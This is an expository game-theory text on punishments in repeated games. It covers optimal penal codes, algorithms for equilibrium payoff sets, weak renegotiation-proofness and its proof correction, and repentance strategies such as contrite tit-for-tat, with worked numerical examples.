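The price floor helps the punishers because it lets firms with low costs flood the market without losing much. Lambertini and Sasaki study a market where the price can fall below cost without limit. For identical products, each firm's output in the stick period is only 5/12, and the minimum δ is 9/32, or about 0.28. The punishment gives each firm a payoff of about 0.085, compared with about 0.111 under Nash reversion. They overstate their result when they present thresholds of this kind as the lowest that any punishment could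 achieve. As *A note on Abreu (1986)* points out, a symmetric punishment that leaves firms with more than their minmax payoffs is not the harshest one available.

A one-period stick can also be too mild to sustain full collusion. If the two products are strong complements, such as a machine and the only material it can process, a firm hurts the other by producing less. Lambertini and Sasaki find that when the products are complementary enough, even cutting output to zero for one period is not a sufficient punishment. The firms must then punish for longer or settle for lower profits.

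### When Nash reversion is already optimal

Nash reversion is the harshest credible punishment whenever the stage-game equilibrium holds every player to the minmax payoff. That is why no penal code can improve on grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma used as the running example.

The same is true of firms that sell identical products and compete by setting prices. In the one-shot game they undercut each other until they earn nothing, which is also their minmax payoff. If n firms share a market at a price above cost but no higher than the monopoly price, a firm that slightly undercuts the others takes all of their sales and earns almost n times as much. According to the LSE notes, collusion at any such price therefore requires δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is 1/2 for two firms. Prices above the monopoly price require more patience.

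### Punishments that differ by offender

A symmetric stick treats the offender and the punisher alike. In a small game from Abreu's 1988 paper, which the LSE notes work through, punishing them differently makes cooperation possible at a lower δ. Two firms each choose a low, medium or high output:

| | Firm 2: low | Firm 2: medium | Firm 2: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: low** | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
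| **Firm 1: medium** | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
| **Firm 1: high** | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

The one-shot equilibrium is medium output for both, worth 7 each, and the minmax payoff is 0. The firms want to sustain 10 each, and either can get 15 by cheating. They can try three punishments:

- Nash reversion works if 10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 7δ, so δ must be at least 5/8, or 0.625.
- A symmetric stick has both firms choose high output once and then return to 10 each. A firm can get 0 by resisting, so it accepts the punishment only if −15(1 − δ) + 10δ ≥ 0, which requires δ ≥ 3/5.
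- A separate punishment for each offender starts with the offender choosing medium output and the other firm high output, for payoffs of −4 and 5. From then on the offender chooses low output and the other medium, which gives them 3 and 15 for ever. The offender accepts this if −4(1 − δ) + 3δ ≥ 0, which requires δ ≥ 4/7, or about 0.571.

Under the separate punishment, the offender never returns to 10, but its first loss is only 4 instead of 15, so a less patient offender will accept the punishment. The other firm is willing to carry it out because it earns more afterwards than it did under cooperation. The threat of a payoff of 0 would deter cheating on the original agreement at any δ of at least 1/3, but below 4/7 neither of these punishments is credible because the offender would not accept it.

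More patience does not always make the available punishments harsher. In another game in the LSE notes, punishment consists of two periods with a payoff of 0, then a return to 2 each, while resisting earns 1. The punishment is worth 2δ², so it is credible once δ reaches about 0.71, where it holds the offender to exactly the minmax payoff of 1. At δ = 0.75 it is worth 1.125, but a three-period punishment would be worth only 0.84, and the offender would resist. Using a public random draw to add a third period with probability 4/9 brings the value back to exactly 1.

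For larger games, the best asymmetric codes are hard to describe. Abreu fully solved the problem for symmetric punishments but only partly for asymmetric ones. He found that under the best unequal agreements, the firm that earns less at first can later become the one that earns more. Lambertini and Sasaki cite work by Val Lambson, who found that when firms differ in size, optimal punishments hold the large firms to their minmax payoffs but not the small ones.

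### Computing the payoffs

The proof that a worst equilibrium exists also suggests a way to calculate it, which Abreu developed with David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti. The method starts with the set of all feasible payoffs. For each combination of actions today, it keeps only the continuation payoffs that make every player willing to act as required, using each player's worst payoff still in the set as the threat. The resulting payoffs and all mixtures of them form a new set, and the process repeats with that set. The sets eventually shrink to the payoffs that players can reach in equilibrium using a public random draw.

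In the running prisoner's dilemma, the calculation starts from the lowest feasible payoff, −1, a threat that no equilibrium could deliver. The first round of the calculation raises the lowest payoff to −δ, and the second raises it to −δ². At δ = 0.5, the threats are −1, −0.5, −0.25 and so on, approaching the worst equilibrium payoff, 0.

Abreu and Sannikov (2014) presented a faster method for two-player games in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with perfect monitoring*. They show that each corner of the final set comes either from repeating one pair of actions forever or from a pair of actions that leaves at least one player exactly indifferent between obeying and deviating. Each pair can produce at most four corners, so the algorithm can discard everything else after each round. A refinement of the proof limits the total to three times the number of action pairs. In a market where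 each of two firms had 15 possible outputs, their program took 0.34 seconds, compared with almost seven minutes for an earlier method. The comparison is rough because the programs were written in different languages.

The method also shows why a punishment cannot be harsher. In one of Abreu and Sannikov's examples, with δ = 0.4, firm 2's worst equilibrium payoff equals its minmax payoff of 0, but firm 1's worst equilibrium payoff is about 0.43. (Their text gives firm 1's minmax payoff as 1, but according to their payoff table it is 0.) To punish firm 1, firm 2 must choose high output and earn 0 when it could earn 4. It will do so only if it expects an average of 6 afterwards, and every equilibrium that gives firm 2 exactly 6 gives firm 1 at least 2.58. Firm 1's payoff therefore stays above its minmax because rewarding firm 2 for the punishment also benefits firm 1.

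With three or more players, the set of equilibrium payoffs can be much more complicated, even though n + 1 paths are still enough to sustain any one outcome. Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov (2020), in *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring*, study games in which conditions can change from period to period and give an example where the set has infinitely many corners.

Abreu's theorem also assumes that players use pure strategies. A pure-strategy equilibrium cannot give a player less than the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to without randomising. Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, distinguishes this limit from the minmax payoff when the others can randomise, which can be lower.

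Another assumption is that players see each other's actions. If they see only a shared noisy signal, the method of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti still works, and *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (2024) gives a practical version of it. According to Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), no comparably simple description exists for a fixed discount factor if each player receives a separate private signal.

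### Penal codes with payments

Penal codes become much simpler if players can pay each other and care only about their expected total payoff, including money. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers*, show that n + 1 numbers then describe every equilibrium payoff in an n-player game: the highest total equilibrium payoff and each player's lowest equilibrium payoff. The players can divide the total in any way that gives each at least their lowest payoff. Payments can also shorten punishments, because an offender can pay a fine after one bad period and return to cooperation.

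Payments also let a patient partner share the gains with a more tempted one. In Goldlücke and Kranz's example of an unequal prisoner's dilemma, cooperation gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of 2. Player 1 gets 5 by cheating alone and player 2 gets 6, but after any deviation they get 0 and 1 respectively for ever. Player 1 will cooperate if δ is at least 0.2, but player 2 will do so only if δ is at least 0.8.

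Suppose that player 1 pays player 2 an amount t at the start of each period after they have both cooperated, and that cooperation ends if player 1 misses a payment. Player 1 then cooperates if δ(4 − t) ≥ 1 − δ, and player 2 if δ(1 + t) ≥ 4(1 − δ). At δ = 1/2, a payment of 3 satisfies both conditions exactly, and player 1 is willing to make it because cooperation is worth 1 to them net of the payment, compared with 0 if it ends. Adding the two conditions gives 5δ ≥ 5(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2, so no payment can bring the threshold below 1/2.

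## The renegotiation objection and weak renegotiation-proofness

Grim trigger and the symmetric stick-and-carrot punishment hurt the innocent as well as the offender, so everyone would be better off ignoring the offence. Farrell and Maskin argue that players who can talk to each other are likely to do so, and that the threat of punishment therefore deters nobody.

### The argument and its premises

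The argument has four steps:

1. Players can talk after a deviation, just as they could before the game began.
2. The deviation is in the past, and the game that remains is the same as the one they started with.
3. Players who could agree on a good equilibrium at the start can agree on one again.
4. They will therefore not carry out a punishment that is worse for all of them than another equilibrium they believe is available. A player who foresees this has no reason to fear the punishment.

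Ray (2006) gives a small example in lecture notes. Two players each choose A, B or C, and they play the game twice. Each gets 4 if both choose A, 3 if both choose B and 1 if both choose C. If one chooses B and the other chooses A, the player who chose B gets 5 and the other gets 0. Any other mismatch gives both 0. Both choosing B and both choosing C are equilibria of the stage game.

The players can sustain A in the first period by agreeing to choose B in the second if both complied, and C if anyone cheated. Cheating raises a player's payoff by 1 today and lowers it by 2 tomorrow, so the threat deters cheating when δ ≥ 1/2. But if they can talk again before the second period, both will prefer B to C whatever happened in the first. The threat is then no longer credible, so they can't sustain A, and they do worse in the first period than they would if they couldn't renegotiate.

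Whether players can talk after a deviation depends on the setting. Ray notes that the usual theory makes sense if the players talk once at the start and then cut off all communication. Competitors who risk prosecution whenever they meet may come close to this. It is much harder to assume in a relationship that consists of communication. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) studies one such relationship, between an adviser and a decision-maker, and compares it to the one between a child who lies and a parent who threatens never to believe the child again. Carrying out the threat would be bad for both, and the parent would much rather talk it over.

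In an infinitely repeated game with a constant discount factor, a defection leaves the remaining game unchanged by construction. The players also know each other's payoffs, so they learn nothing new about each other from a defection. In real relationships, a defection might be informative. A firm whose partner cheats may conclude that the partner is short of cash or never meant to keep the agreement. It may then refuse the partner's offer of a new agreement because it expects another breach.

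The third step is the most controversial. One reply is that history may legitimately select a bad continuation. Players need some basis for their expectations about each other, and past behaviour is an obvious one. If each expects the other to defect after a defection, both are right to defect, and nothing in the definition of an equilibrium requires them to find the best one available. Farrell and Maskin answer that this is inconsistent with how economists use the theory. Most applications assume that the players reach an efficient equilibrium, which seems to presuppose that they negotiate before the game starts. It is then odd to assume that they lose this ability the first time someone cheats. This answer is convincing only if negotiation produced the cooperation, because players who follow a convention that nobody negotiated have no earlier agreement to repeat.

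Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, raise a different objection. They add a stage to each period in which one player may get to propose a new plan, which the other accepts or refuses. Proposing to drop a punishment is then a move in the game, and an equilibrium can deter it like any other deviation. Suppose that in the running prisoner's dilemma example a punishment is worth 1 to each player, and player 1 proposes a return to cooperation, worth 2 each. If refusing leads to a continuation worth 0.5 to player 1 and 2.3 to player 2, player 2 will refuse. Player 1 foresees this and makes no proposal, since staying in the punishment is worth 1 rather than 0.5. Safronov and Strulovici compare this to rewarding someone who turns down a bribe and exposes the person who offered it.

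Their result holds even if players take what they say to each other seriously, since in their model players must carry out any equilibrium that one proposes and the other accepts. Farrell and Maskin assume that the original agreement has no force once the players have moved to a new one. Their argument therefore requires both that players can talk and that a player can't be punished for suggesting leniency.

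### What history can decide

Farrell and Maskin think it is too extreme to argue that, because the past is sunk, it should not affect behaviour at all. The players would then do the same thing after every history, nobody could threaten anything, and repetition could not sustain cooperation. They also think subgame perfection goes too far in the other direction, because it allows history to move the players to a continuation equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another one.

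Under weak renegotiation-proofness, the continuation equilibrium that players choose may depend on history, but it must come from a set in which none is worse for both players than another, because they would not accept a continuation if both preferred a different one in the set. An offender can still be punished, provided that the other player does not lose as well.

The corresponding condition is weak renegotiation-proofness (WRP). A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuation equilibria Pareto-dominates another. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently arrived at the same definition, which they called internal consistency.

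Grim trigger fails this test at every discount factor, since one of its continuation equilibria gives each player 2 and the other gives each player 0. The symmetric stick-and-carrot punishment fails because all firms would be better off skipping its first period and going straight to the carrot. The mutual minmaxing that Fudenberg and Maskin use for two players also fails, because each player's payoff has to fall before it can recover.

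Rewarding the punisher later does not guarantee that an equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP). In Abreu's game with low, medium and high outputs, there is a separate punishment for each offender. The offender gets −4 in the first period of the punishment and 3 in every later period, while the other firm gets 5 and then 15. Both firms would gain by skipping the first period, so the equilibrium is not WRP.

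At the other extreme, an equilibrium in which the players repeat a stage-game equilibrium whatever happens is always WRP, because it has only one continuation equilibrium and so no others to compare. Every finite game therefore has at least one WRP equilibrium, but in the prisoner's dilemma it may be permanent defection, even though both players would prefer cooperation. Farrell and Maskin regard WRP as necessary but not sufficient for an equilibrium to survive renegotiation. Their stronger condition, strong renegotiation-proofness, adds comparisons with other WRP equilibria. Kivinen and Kuzmics report little disagreement that WRP is necessary. Safronov and Strulovici disagree, because in their model some equilibria that are not WRP survive explicit negotiation.

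### Which payoffs are weakly renegotiation-proof

Farrell and Maskin's Theorem 1 makes it possible to find the WRP payoffs of a two-player game from the stage game alone. Let v₁ and v₂ be the average payoffs that the players want to sustain, each above the player's minmax payoff. Patient players can sustain them in a WRP equilibrium if, for each player i, there is a pair of actions aⁱ such that

- player i's best response to the other player's action in aⁱ earns less than vᵢ, and
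- the other player, j, gets at least vⱼ when both play aⁱ.

The action pair a¹ punishes player 1, and a² punishes player 2. When player i is punished, i must do badly even when resisting, and the other player, j, must do at least as well as under the agreement.

The players start with the agreed actions. If player i deviates, they play aⁱ for t periods and then return to the agreement. If player i resists, the punishment starts again, and if player j refuses to punish, player j's own punishment begins. The value of the punishment to player i is

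pᵢ = (1 − δᵗ)gᵢ + δᵗvᵢ

where gᵢ is what player i gets in each period of it. The punishment is long enough for patient players if one period of the highest payoff in the game, followed by t periods of gᵢ, adds up to less than t + 1 periods of vᵢ. When δ is close to 1, pᵢ is also close to vᵢ, and so above what player i could get by resisting. Player j has no reason to cut the punishment short, since it pays at least vⱼ in every period. As the punishment proceeds, player i's payoff rises towards vᵢ while player j's falls towards vⱼ or stays the same, so the two never both gain by moving to another stage of the equilibrium.

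In Abreu's three-output game, for example, cooperation gives each firm 10. To punish firm 1, firm 1 can choose low output and firm 2 medium output for a single period, which gives them 3 and 15. They then return to 10 each. Firm 1 could earn 7 by resisting, so it accepts the punishment if 3(1 − δ) + 10δ ≥ 7, which requires δ ≥ 4/7. To deter cheating in the first place, the punishment must satisfy

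10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + δ(3 + 7δ),

which holds when δ ≥ 5/7, or about 0.71. Nash reversion needed only 0.625 and Abreu's asymmetric punishment about 0.571, but neither is WRP.

Conversely, if v is WRP at any discount factor, action pairs of this kind must exist, except that player i's best response may earn exactly vᵢ. To see why, take any WRP equilibrium worth v and, among the continuations that are worst for player 1, choose the one that is best for player 2. Player 2 must get at least v₂ from it, because otherwise both players would prefer to go back to the start of the equilibrium.

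Player 2 must also get at least v₂ in the first period of the punishment. If player 2 got less in that period than the average from the whole punishment, player 2 would expect more than this average from the next period on. Since the equilibrium is WRP, player 1 could not also do better from then on. The later continuation would then be just as bad for player 1 and better for player 2, which contradicts how we chose the punishment. Finally, player 1's best response in the first period cannot earn more than v₁, or player 1 would resist and restart the punishment.

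This is stricter than the folk theorem's requirement, which allows the punishers' reward to come after the punishment. In a WRP equilibrium, the worst punishment has to benefit the punisher from its first period, because players waiting for a reward could agree to move to it immediately.

### A gap in the proof

Farrell and Maskin's proof that the conditions are sufficient contains an error that went uncorrected for almost three decades. The error concerns payoffs that the players can reach only by changing their actions from period to period. The players must then choose a sequence in which neither the agreement nor any punishment ever becomes worse for both than another stage of the equilibrium. Farrell and Maskin draw a line from the payoffs of one punishment through v and claim that the players can reach a point on the far side of v by randomising independently.

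Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, gives a counterexample. Player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and the payoffs are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Down** | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |

The players want to sustain payoffs of 2.5 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. With a shared random draw, they could get these payoffs by playing Up and Right half the time, Down and Left three eighths of the time, and actions worth 0 otherwise. But if they randomise independently, they sometimes miscoordinate and cannot reach these payoffs in a single period. Günther finds punishments that satisfy both of Theorem 1's conditions, but with these punishments neither line reaches a point the players could use. Other punishments work in this game, but the theorem should hold for any punishments that satisfy its conditions.

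In a working paper, Günther replaces the faulty step with a different sequence of actions and a new punishment, and claims that the original theorem survives unchanged. The published version, *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019), proves the result under slightly more demanding conditions. According to Kivinen and Kuzmics, at least one of the two punishers must get strictly more during the punishment than under the agreement. The correction does not affect the converse and makes little practical difference, since in most applications punishers can be given strictly more, and the original proof still works when the players can reach v by repeating one pair of actions.

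### What renegotiation costs in particular games

With two patient players, WRP can rule out some of the folk theorem's payoffs. How many it rules out depends on how well one player can do while holding down the other's payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the offender's punishment is to cooperate while the injured player defects. The injured player then gets 3, and the offender can get at most 0 by resisting. No agreement that gives the offender more than the minmax payoff could give the injured player as much as 3, so all the payoffs in the folk theorem are also WRP if the players are sufficiently patient.

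**Firms choosing quantities.** In the market used earlier, where the price is 1 − Q and there are no costs, two firms can earn at most 1/4 between them. Farrell and Maskin, who use the same market on a different scale, find that patient firms can divide this profit in any way that gives each of them more than 1/9 of it. Let s be firm 1's share. The best way to punish firm 1 is for it to produce nothing while firm 2 produces q, so that firm 2 earns q(1 − q) and firm 1 could earn (1 − q)²/4 by resisting. The punishment must satisfy

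(1 − q)²/4 < s/4 and q(1 − q) ≥ (1 − s)/4.

When firm 2 produces more, resistance becomes less profitable for firm 1, but above an output of 1/2 firm 2's profit falls too. The two conditions are compatible only if s > 1/9. At s = 1/9, firm 2 would have to produce 2/3 to keep firm 1 out, and would earn 8/9 of the maximum joint profit, no more than its share under the agreement.

An equal split is much easier to sustain. The offender can stay out of the market for one period while the other firm earns the monopoly profit of 1/4, after which each again earns 1/8. The offender could earn 1/16 by resisting, so it accepts the punishment if δ/8 ≥ 1/16, or δ ≥ 1/2. This threshold is slightly lower than the 0.53 required for Nash reversion. The one-period price collapse worked at any δ ≥ 1/8, but both firms would agree to skip it.

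Punishing is harder when firms with identical products compete on price. If the punisher charges a fixed price at which it makes a profit, the offender can slightly undercut it and earn almost as much. If firms did not randomise, each firm's profit under the agreement would have to exceed the other's, which is impossible, so the only weakly renegotiation-proof outcome would be the one-shot equilibrium with zero profits.

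The punisher can do better by choosing its price at random. Set the maximum joint profit to 1, and suppose that firm 1 gets a share v of it. During the punishment, firm 1 charges so much that it sells nothing. If it instead chose a price at which serving the whole market would earn y, it would make a sale only if firm 2 happened to charge more. To keep firm 1's expected profit down to v, firm 2 must charge more with a probability of no more than v/y. The highest expected profit that firm 2 can get within this limit is v(1 − ln v). It has to be at least firm 2's share of 1 − v, so

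v(2 − ln v) ≥ 1,

which requires v to be at least about 0.318. Each firm must therefore get almost a third of the joint profit, compared with a ninth when firms choose quantities.

This result depends on Farrell and Maskin's assumption that players can see the probabilities with which others randomise, as well as the actions they choose. During the punishment, firm 2 earns most by charging the monopoly price every time, and firm 1 would then undercut it. If firm 1 can see only the prices, later payoffs have to vary with firm 2's price to make firm 2 randomise. Farrell and Maskin say their assumption is not strictly necessary, but Safronov and Strulovici dispute this because some of the resulting continuations may Pareto-dominate others.

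In Farrell and Maskin's advertising example, a firm can run a "dirty" campaign that turns its rival's heavy advertising against the rival. Each firm's best efficient outcome gives it a payoff of 3 and its rival 0. But a firm can get at most 2 while punishing its rival hard enough, so no WRP equilibrium can give it more than 2, however patient the firms are.

In a modified version of stone, paper, scissors, the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, and both get 0 if they choose the same action. The only stage-game equilibrium is to choose each action with probability 1/3, which is worth 1/3 to each player. Patient players could get about 1/2 each by taking turns to win, and without renegotiation they could sustain this.

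With renegotiation, the players can sustain only 1/3. Suppose player 2 is punishing player 1, and chooses stone more often than anything else. Player 1 can respond with paper and win whenever player 2 chooses stone. Player 2 cannot win more often than this, because each of player 1's actions loses to only one of player 2's, and player 2 chooses none of them more often than stone. Player 1 can therefore do at least as well by resisting as player 2 does by punishing, so by Theorem 1, v₁ is at least v₂. The same argument with the players reversed shows that v₂ is at least v₁, so the two payoffs are equal after every history. If one continuation were worth more than another, it would be worth more to both players, which WRP does not allow. All continuations are therefore worth the same, nobody can be punished, and the players must play the stage-game equilibrium in every period.

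### Efficient equilibria usually exist

The stone-paper-scissors result is fragile. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, point out that a slight change in the payoffs can restore an efficient WRP equilibrium for patient players. They prove that such an equilibrium exists in generic two-player games with finitely many actions. "Generic" means that an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can turn any game without such an equilibrium into a game with one, and that sufficiently small further changes will not undo this.

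Evans and Maskin's proof moves along the set of efficient payoffs, from the point that is worst for player 1 to the point that is best. By continuity, both players can be punished as Theorem 1 requires at some point on this path, at least if the inequalities need not be strict. Evans and Maskin then show that, except in special cases, either the stage game has an efficient equilibrium or the offender's inequality can be made strict for both players. They use Theorem 1 in its original form, so their proof may need the same correction.

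The equilibrium they find is efficient when play begins, but its punishments may not be. It may also divide the gains very differently from the equilibrium one player would have preferred. Kivinen and Kuzmics show this for an adviser who knows the facts and a decision-maker who does not. The two want somewhat different decisions, and the adviser's messages need not be true and don't directly affect the adviser's payoff. Without renegotiation, a patient decision-maker can get their ideal outcome, in which the adviser always tells the truth and the decision-maker uses it entirely for their own benefit. To achieve this, the decision-maker threatens to ignore the adviser for ever after a lie.

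Under WRP, the decision-maker cannot get close to the highest possible payoff at any discount factor. Punishing the adviser must give the decision-maker at least as much as the agreement does. If the agreement already gives the decision-maker the highest possible payoff, a punishment can match it only if the adviser tells the truth and the decision-maker acts on it. But an adviser who is believed can gain by lying, so this does not work as a punishment. To keep the adviser honest, the decision-maker has to compromise and sometimes choose what the adviser wants. In one version of the model, the decision-maker's best WRP payoff falls as the adviser's bias grows, whereas without renegotiation the bias does not affect the best payoff.

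## Repentance punishments that reward the injured party

When Farrell first proposed a renegotiation-proofness condition in 1983, he conjectured that only permanent defection would satisfy it in the prisoner's dilemma. The familiar punishment for a defector is for both players to defect, which hurts them both. But *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986) presents a punishment that always benefits the punisher. It lets patient players sustain any feasible payoffs above the minmax. A review of the published version, *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), calls Farrell's conjecture "spectacularly wrong". Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, accepted the correction and announced the more general result that became their Theorem 1.

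The idea is a repentance punishment. The offender cooperates while the injured player defects, and then both return to cooperation.

### One period of repentance

In the running game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. A player who defects alone saves the 1 and deprives the other of the 3. One period of repentance reverses these roles, as follows:

1. Both players cooperate until one of them defects alone.
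2. In the next period, the offender cooperates and the injured player defects, for payoffs of −1 and 3.
3. If the offender cooperated as required, both return to cooperation. If not, step 2 starts again.

If both defect at once when neither owes repentance, they ignore it and carry on cooperating. At the start of the punishment, the average payoffs are

offender: −1(1 − δ) + 2δ = 3δ − 1

injured player: 3(1 − δ) + 2δ = 3 − δ.

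At δ = 0.9, the defector's payoff is 1.7 and the injured player's is 2.1, compared with 2 for each player if nobody had defected. A player can be in only three situations, so there are three deviations to check.

| Situation | The strategy prescribes | Value of following it | Value of departing once | Following it pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody owes repentance | Cooperate | 2 | 3(1 − δ) + δ(3δ − 1) | δ ≥ 1/3 |
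| This player owes repentance | Cooperate | 3δ − 1 | δ(3δ − 1) | δ ≥ 1/3 |
| The other player owes repentance | Defect | 3 − δ | 2 | Always |

The first two rows give the same threshold because the player faces the same choice in both. Defecting gains the player 1 today but lowers tomorrow's payoff from 2 to −1, so following the strategy is at least as good when 3δ ≥ 1. In the third row, the injured player gives up 1 by showing mercy and gains nothing later, since cooperation resumes next period either way.

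The threshold of 1/3 is the same as for grim trigger, although repentance is usually much milder. At δ = 0.9, a player who has just defected can expect 1.7 under repentance and 0 under grim trigger. At δ = 1/3, the offender can expect 0 under both.

The last step is to check that the players would not agree to skip the punishment. The continuation payoffs are (2, 2) under cooperation, (3δ − 1, 3 − δ) if player 1 is the offender, and (3 − δ, 3δ − 1) if player 2 is. For every δ under 1, 3 − δ is above 2 and 3δ − 1 is below 2, so none of the three dominates another and the equilibrium is WRP. No feasible payoffs would be better for both players than repentance followed by cooperation, because (−1, 3) and (2, 2) lie on the same efficient edge of the feasible set.

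The exact match with grim trigger depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 3.5 instead of 3, grim trigger would require a δ of at least 3/7, or about 0.43, while one period of repentance would require at least 1/2. The players could close this gap by using a public random draw to decide whether the offender must repent for a second period. If instead a lone defector gets 3 but a lone cooperator gets −2, grim trigger still works at 1/3, but an offender will accept a period of −2 only if δ is at least 1/2. A longer repentance would be even harder to accept.

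### Why the offender submits

An offender who defects again gets 0 instead of −1 today but must still go through the same period of repentance tomorrow. At δ = 0.9, submitting at once is worth 1.7, submitting one period late is worth 1.53, and never submitting is worth 0. The offender therefore submits purely out of self-interest, provided that the injured player will keep defecting until the offender has done so.

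The injured player will hold out if they expect the offender to give in next time. If they instead expect one more refusal, holding out is worth δ(3 − δ), since both players get 0 today and the repentance comes tomorrow. This is less than 2 for every δ below 1. Both players would then rather agree to forget the offence, because the injured player gains only 1 from the repentance and loses 2 by waiting for it.

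An offender with a reputation for stubbornness might therefore escape punishment. The theory rules this out by assuming that after any number of refusals, both players still expect the offender to submit in the next period. A longer repentance makes the injured player more willing to wait. With three periods of repentance and δ = 0.9, waiting through one more refusal is worth about 2.04 to the injured player, slightly more than forgiving. The offender still prefers submitting to refusing.

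### What repentance requires

First, the stage game must have a punishment of the kind that Theorem 1 requires. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploiting the offender gives the injured player a higher payoff than any agreement could. For this reason, Farrell and Maskin call van Damme's finding that WRP requires no extra patience "atypical". In most of their other examples, including the market where firms choose quantities, the best punishment depends on the agreement it protects, and some agreements have no suitable punishment.

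Repentance also becomes less secure if the players can pay each other. The punishment lowers their combined payoff from 4 to 2 for a period, so both could gain by replacing it with a fine. The injured player would accept any fine of at least 1, and the offender would pay up to 3. But deterring the original offence requires a fine of at least 1/δ, or about 1.11 at δ = 0.9. If the offender can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the fine will be only 1, which is slightly too small to deter the offence. If the injured player makes the offer, the fine can be as high as 3, which deters the offence as strongly as repentance would.

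Finally, the players must know who cheated. Two firms that see only the market price may be unable to tell whether one of them cheated or demand was weak, so they cannot single out either firm to repent. Simultaneous cheating is less of a problem in theory, since each player considers only their own deviations and any fixed rule for whom to punish will do. Farrell and Maskin punish player 2 in that case.

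### Groups of three or more

Repentance still works in larger groups if each member can treat the others differently. For example, three countries that set separate tariffs on each other's goods can settle offences pair by pair. The injured country raises its tariff on the offender's goods while the offender keeps its own tariff low. Repentance is harder to arrange when each member's action affects everyone.

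Suppose each of three players can contribute to a common project. Contributing costs a player 1 and gives each of the other two 1.5, so each player gets 2 if they all contribute. Player 1 has failed to contribute and now has to repent. If player 1 repents by contributing alone, the payoffs are −1, 1.5 and 1.5. Everyone is worse off than under cooperation, including the two players the punishment was meant to compensate, so all three would agree to skip it.

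The group could instead let only player 2 stop contributing for a period. Player 2 then gets 3, and players 1 and 3 get 0.5 each. This punishment satisfies the WRP condition because player 2 would object to skipping it, and it deters cheating if δ is at least 2/3. But player 3, who did nothing wrong, loses as much as the offender. As a group grows, WRP becomes a weaker test, because one member who benefits from a punishment is enough to prevent a unanimous agreement to drop it.

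Farrell and Maskin say that their results extend formally to three or more players, but they doubt that WRP is the right concept there. Some members could renegotiate without the rest, and members can also commit an offence together. If a contribution gave each of the others only 0.9, each player would get 0.8 when everyone contributed, but two players who both stopped contributing would get 0.9 each. The usual rule of ignoring simultaneous deviations would let them do this every period. A group therefore needs rules for dividing the blame, and those rules must withstand agreements among any subset of its members.

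### Mistakes and contrite tit-for-tat

So far, repentance has been a threat that the players never have to carry out. If players sometimes defect by mistake, they will have to carry it out regularly, and it then matters how much the punishment lowers payoffs. In a 1986 book, the economist Robert Sugden proposed a strategy for this situation, known as contrite tit-for-tat. Robert Boyd took it up in 1989.

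Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, define the strategy using each player's *standing*, which is either good or bad. A player who cooperates is in good standing. A player who defects falls into bad standing unless the defection was justified, meaning that they were in good standing and the other player was not. A contrite player defects only when justified and otherwise cooperates.

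If one of two players using contrite tit-for-tat defects by mistake, that player cooperates in the next period while the other defects. Both are then in good standing and return to cooperation. Contrite tit-for-tat prescribes the same moves as one period of repentance after this and every other history, so it is subgame perfect in the running game when δ is at least 1/3. At δ = 0.9, retaliating is worth 2.1 to a contrite player, slightly more than the 2 from ignoring the offence. Under ordinary tit-for-tat, retaliating is worth only 1.1.

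Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022), in *It's Payback Time*, calculated how much this matters, using the rules of an experiment in which a player's intended move sometimes switched to the opposite one. They call the one-period repentance strategy "Payback". With the most favourable payoffs in the experiment and an error rate of one in eight, two players who use it can expect a total of 38.8 over the whole game. Two tit-for-tat players can expect 30.6, and two grim-trigger players, whose cooperation ends permanently after the first mistake, can expect 19.6. Without errors, any of these pairs would get 48.

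Repentance and grim trigger require the same patience in these games unless players make errors. Repentance then requires less, because players have more to lose from cheating if cooperation survives their mistakes. In the least favourable version of the experiment, the threshold for the probability of continuing is 0.85 for repentance and 0.91 for grim trigger. The probability was 0.875, so only repentance could sustain cooperation. Bigoni and colleagues note that grim trigger can require less patience than repentance in prisoner's dilemmas with other payoffs when error rates are small.

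Contrition repairs only a player's own mistakes, which limits its usefulness against other kinds of opponents. If an ordinary tit-for-tat player defects by mistake against a contrite one, the contrite player retaliates. The tit-for-tat player copies the retaliation, the contrite player treats this as a new offence, and the two alternate defections indefinitely. Generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes lets a defection pass, would eventually end this cycle. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to errors, and that contrition restores cooperation even faster among players who have.

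Contrition fails when players misperceive each other's moves. Suppose both have cooperated, but player 1 wrongly believes player 2 defected. Player 1 defects in response and considers this justified. Player 2 sees an unprovoked offence and defects in the next period, while player 1, thinking the matter settled, returns to cooperation. Player 1 sees player 2's defection as a second offence. Each player retaliates in turn and neither repents, because each believes the other is at fault. Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that contrite tit-for-tat does very well in evolving populations when players sometimes make the wrong move, but cannot persist when they can also misread each other's moves.

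### When exploiting the offender is not enough

Repentance works in the prisoner's dilemma partly because a player gets 3 by exploiting the offender but only 2 by cooperating. In Kivinen and Kuzmics's model, the decision-maker has no such incentive to punish a dishonest adviser if the agreement already gives the decision-maker the highest possible payoff.

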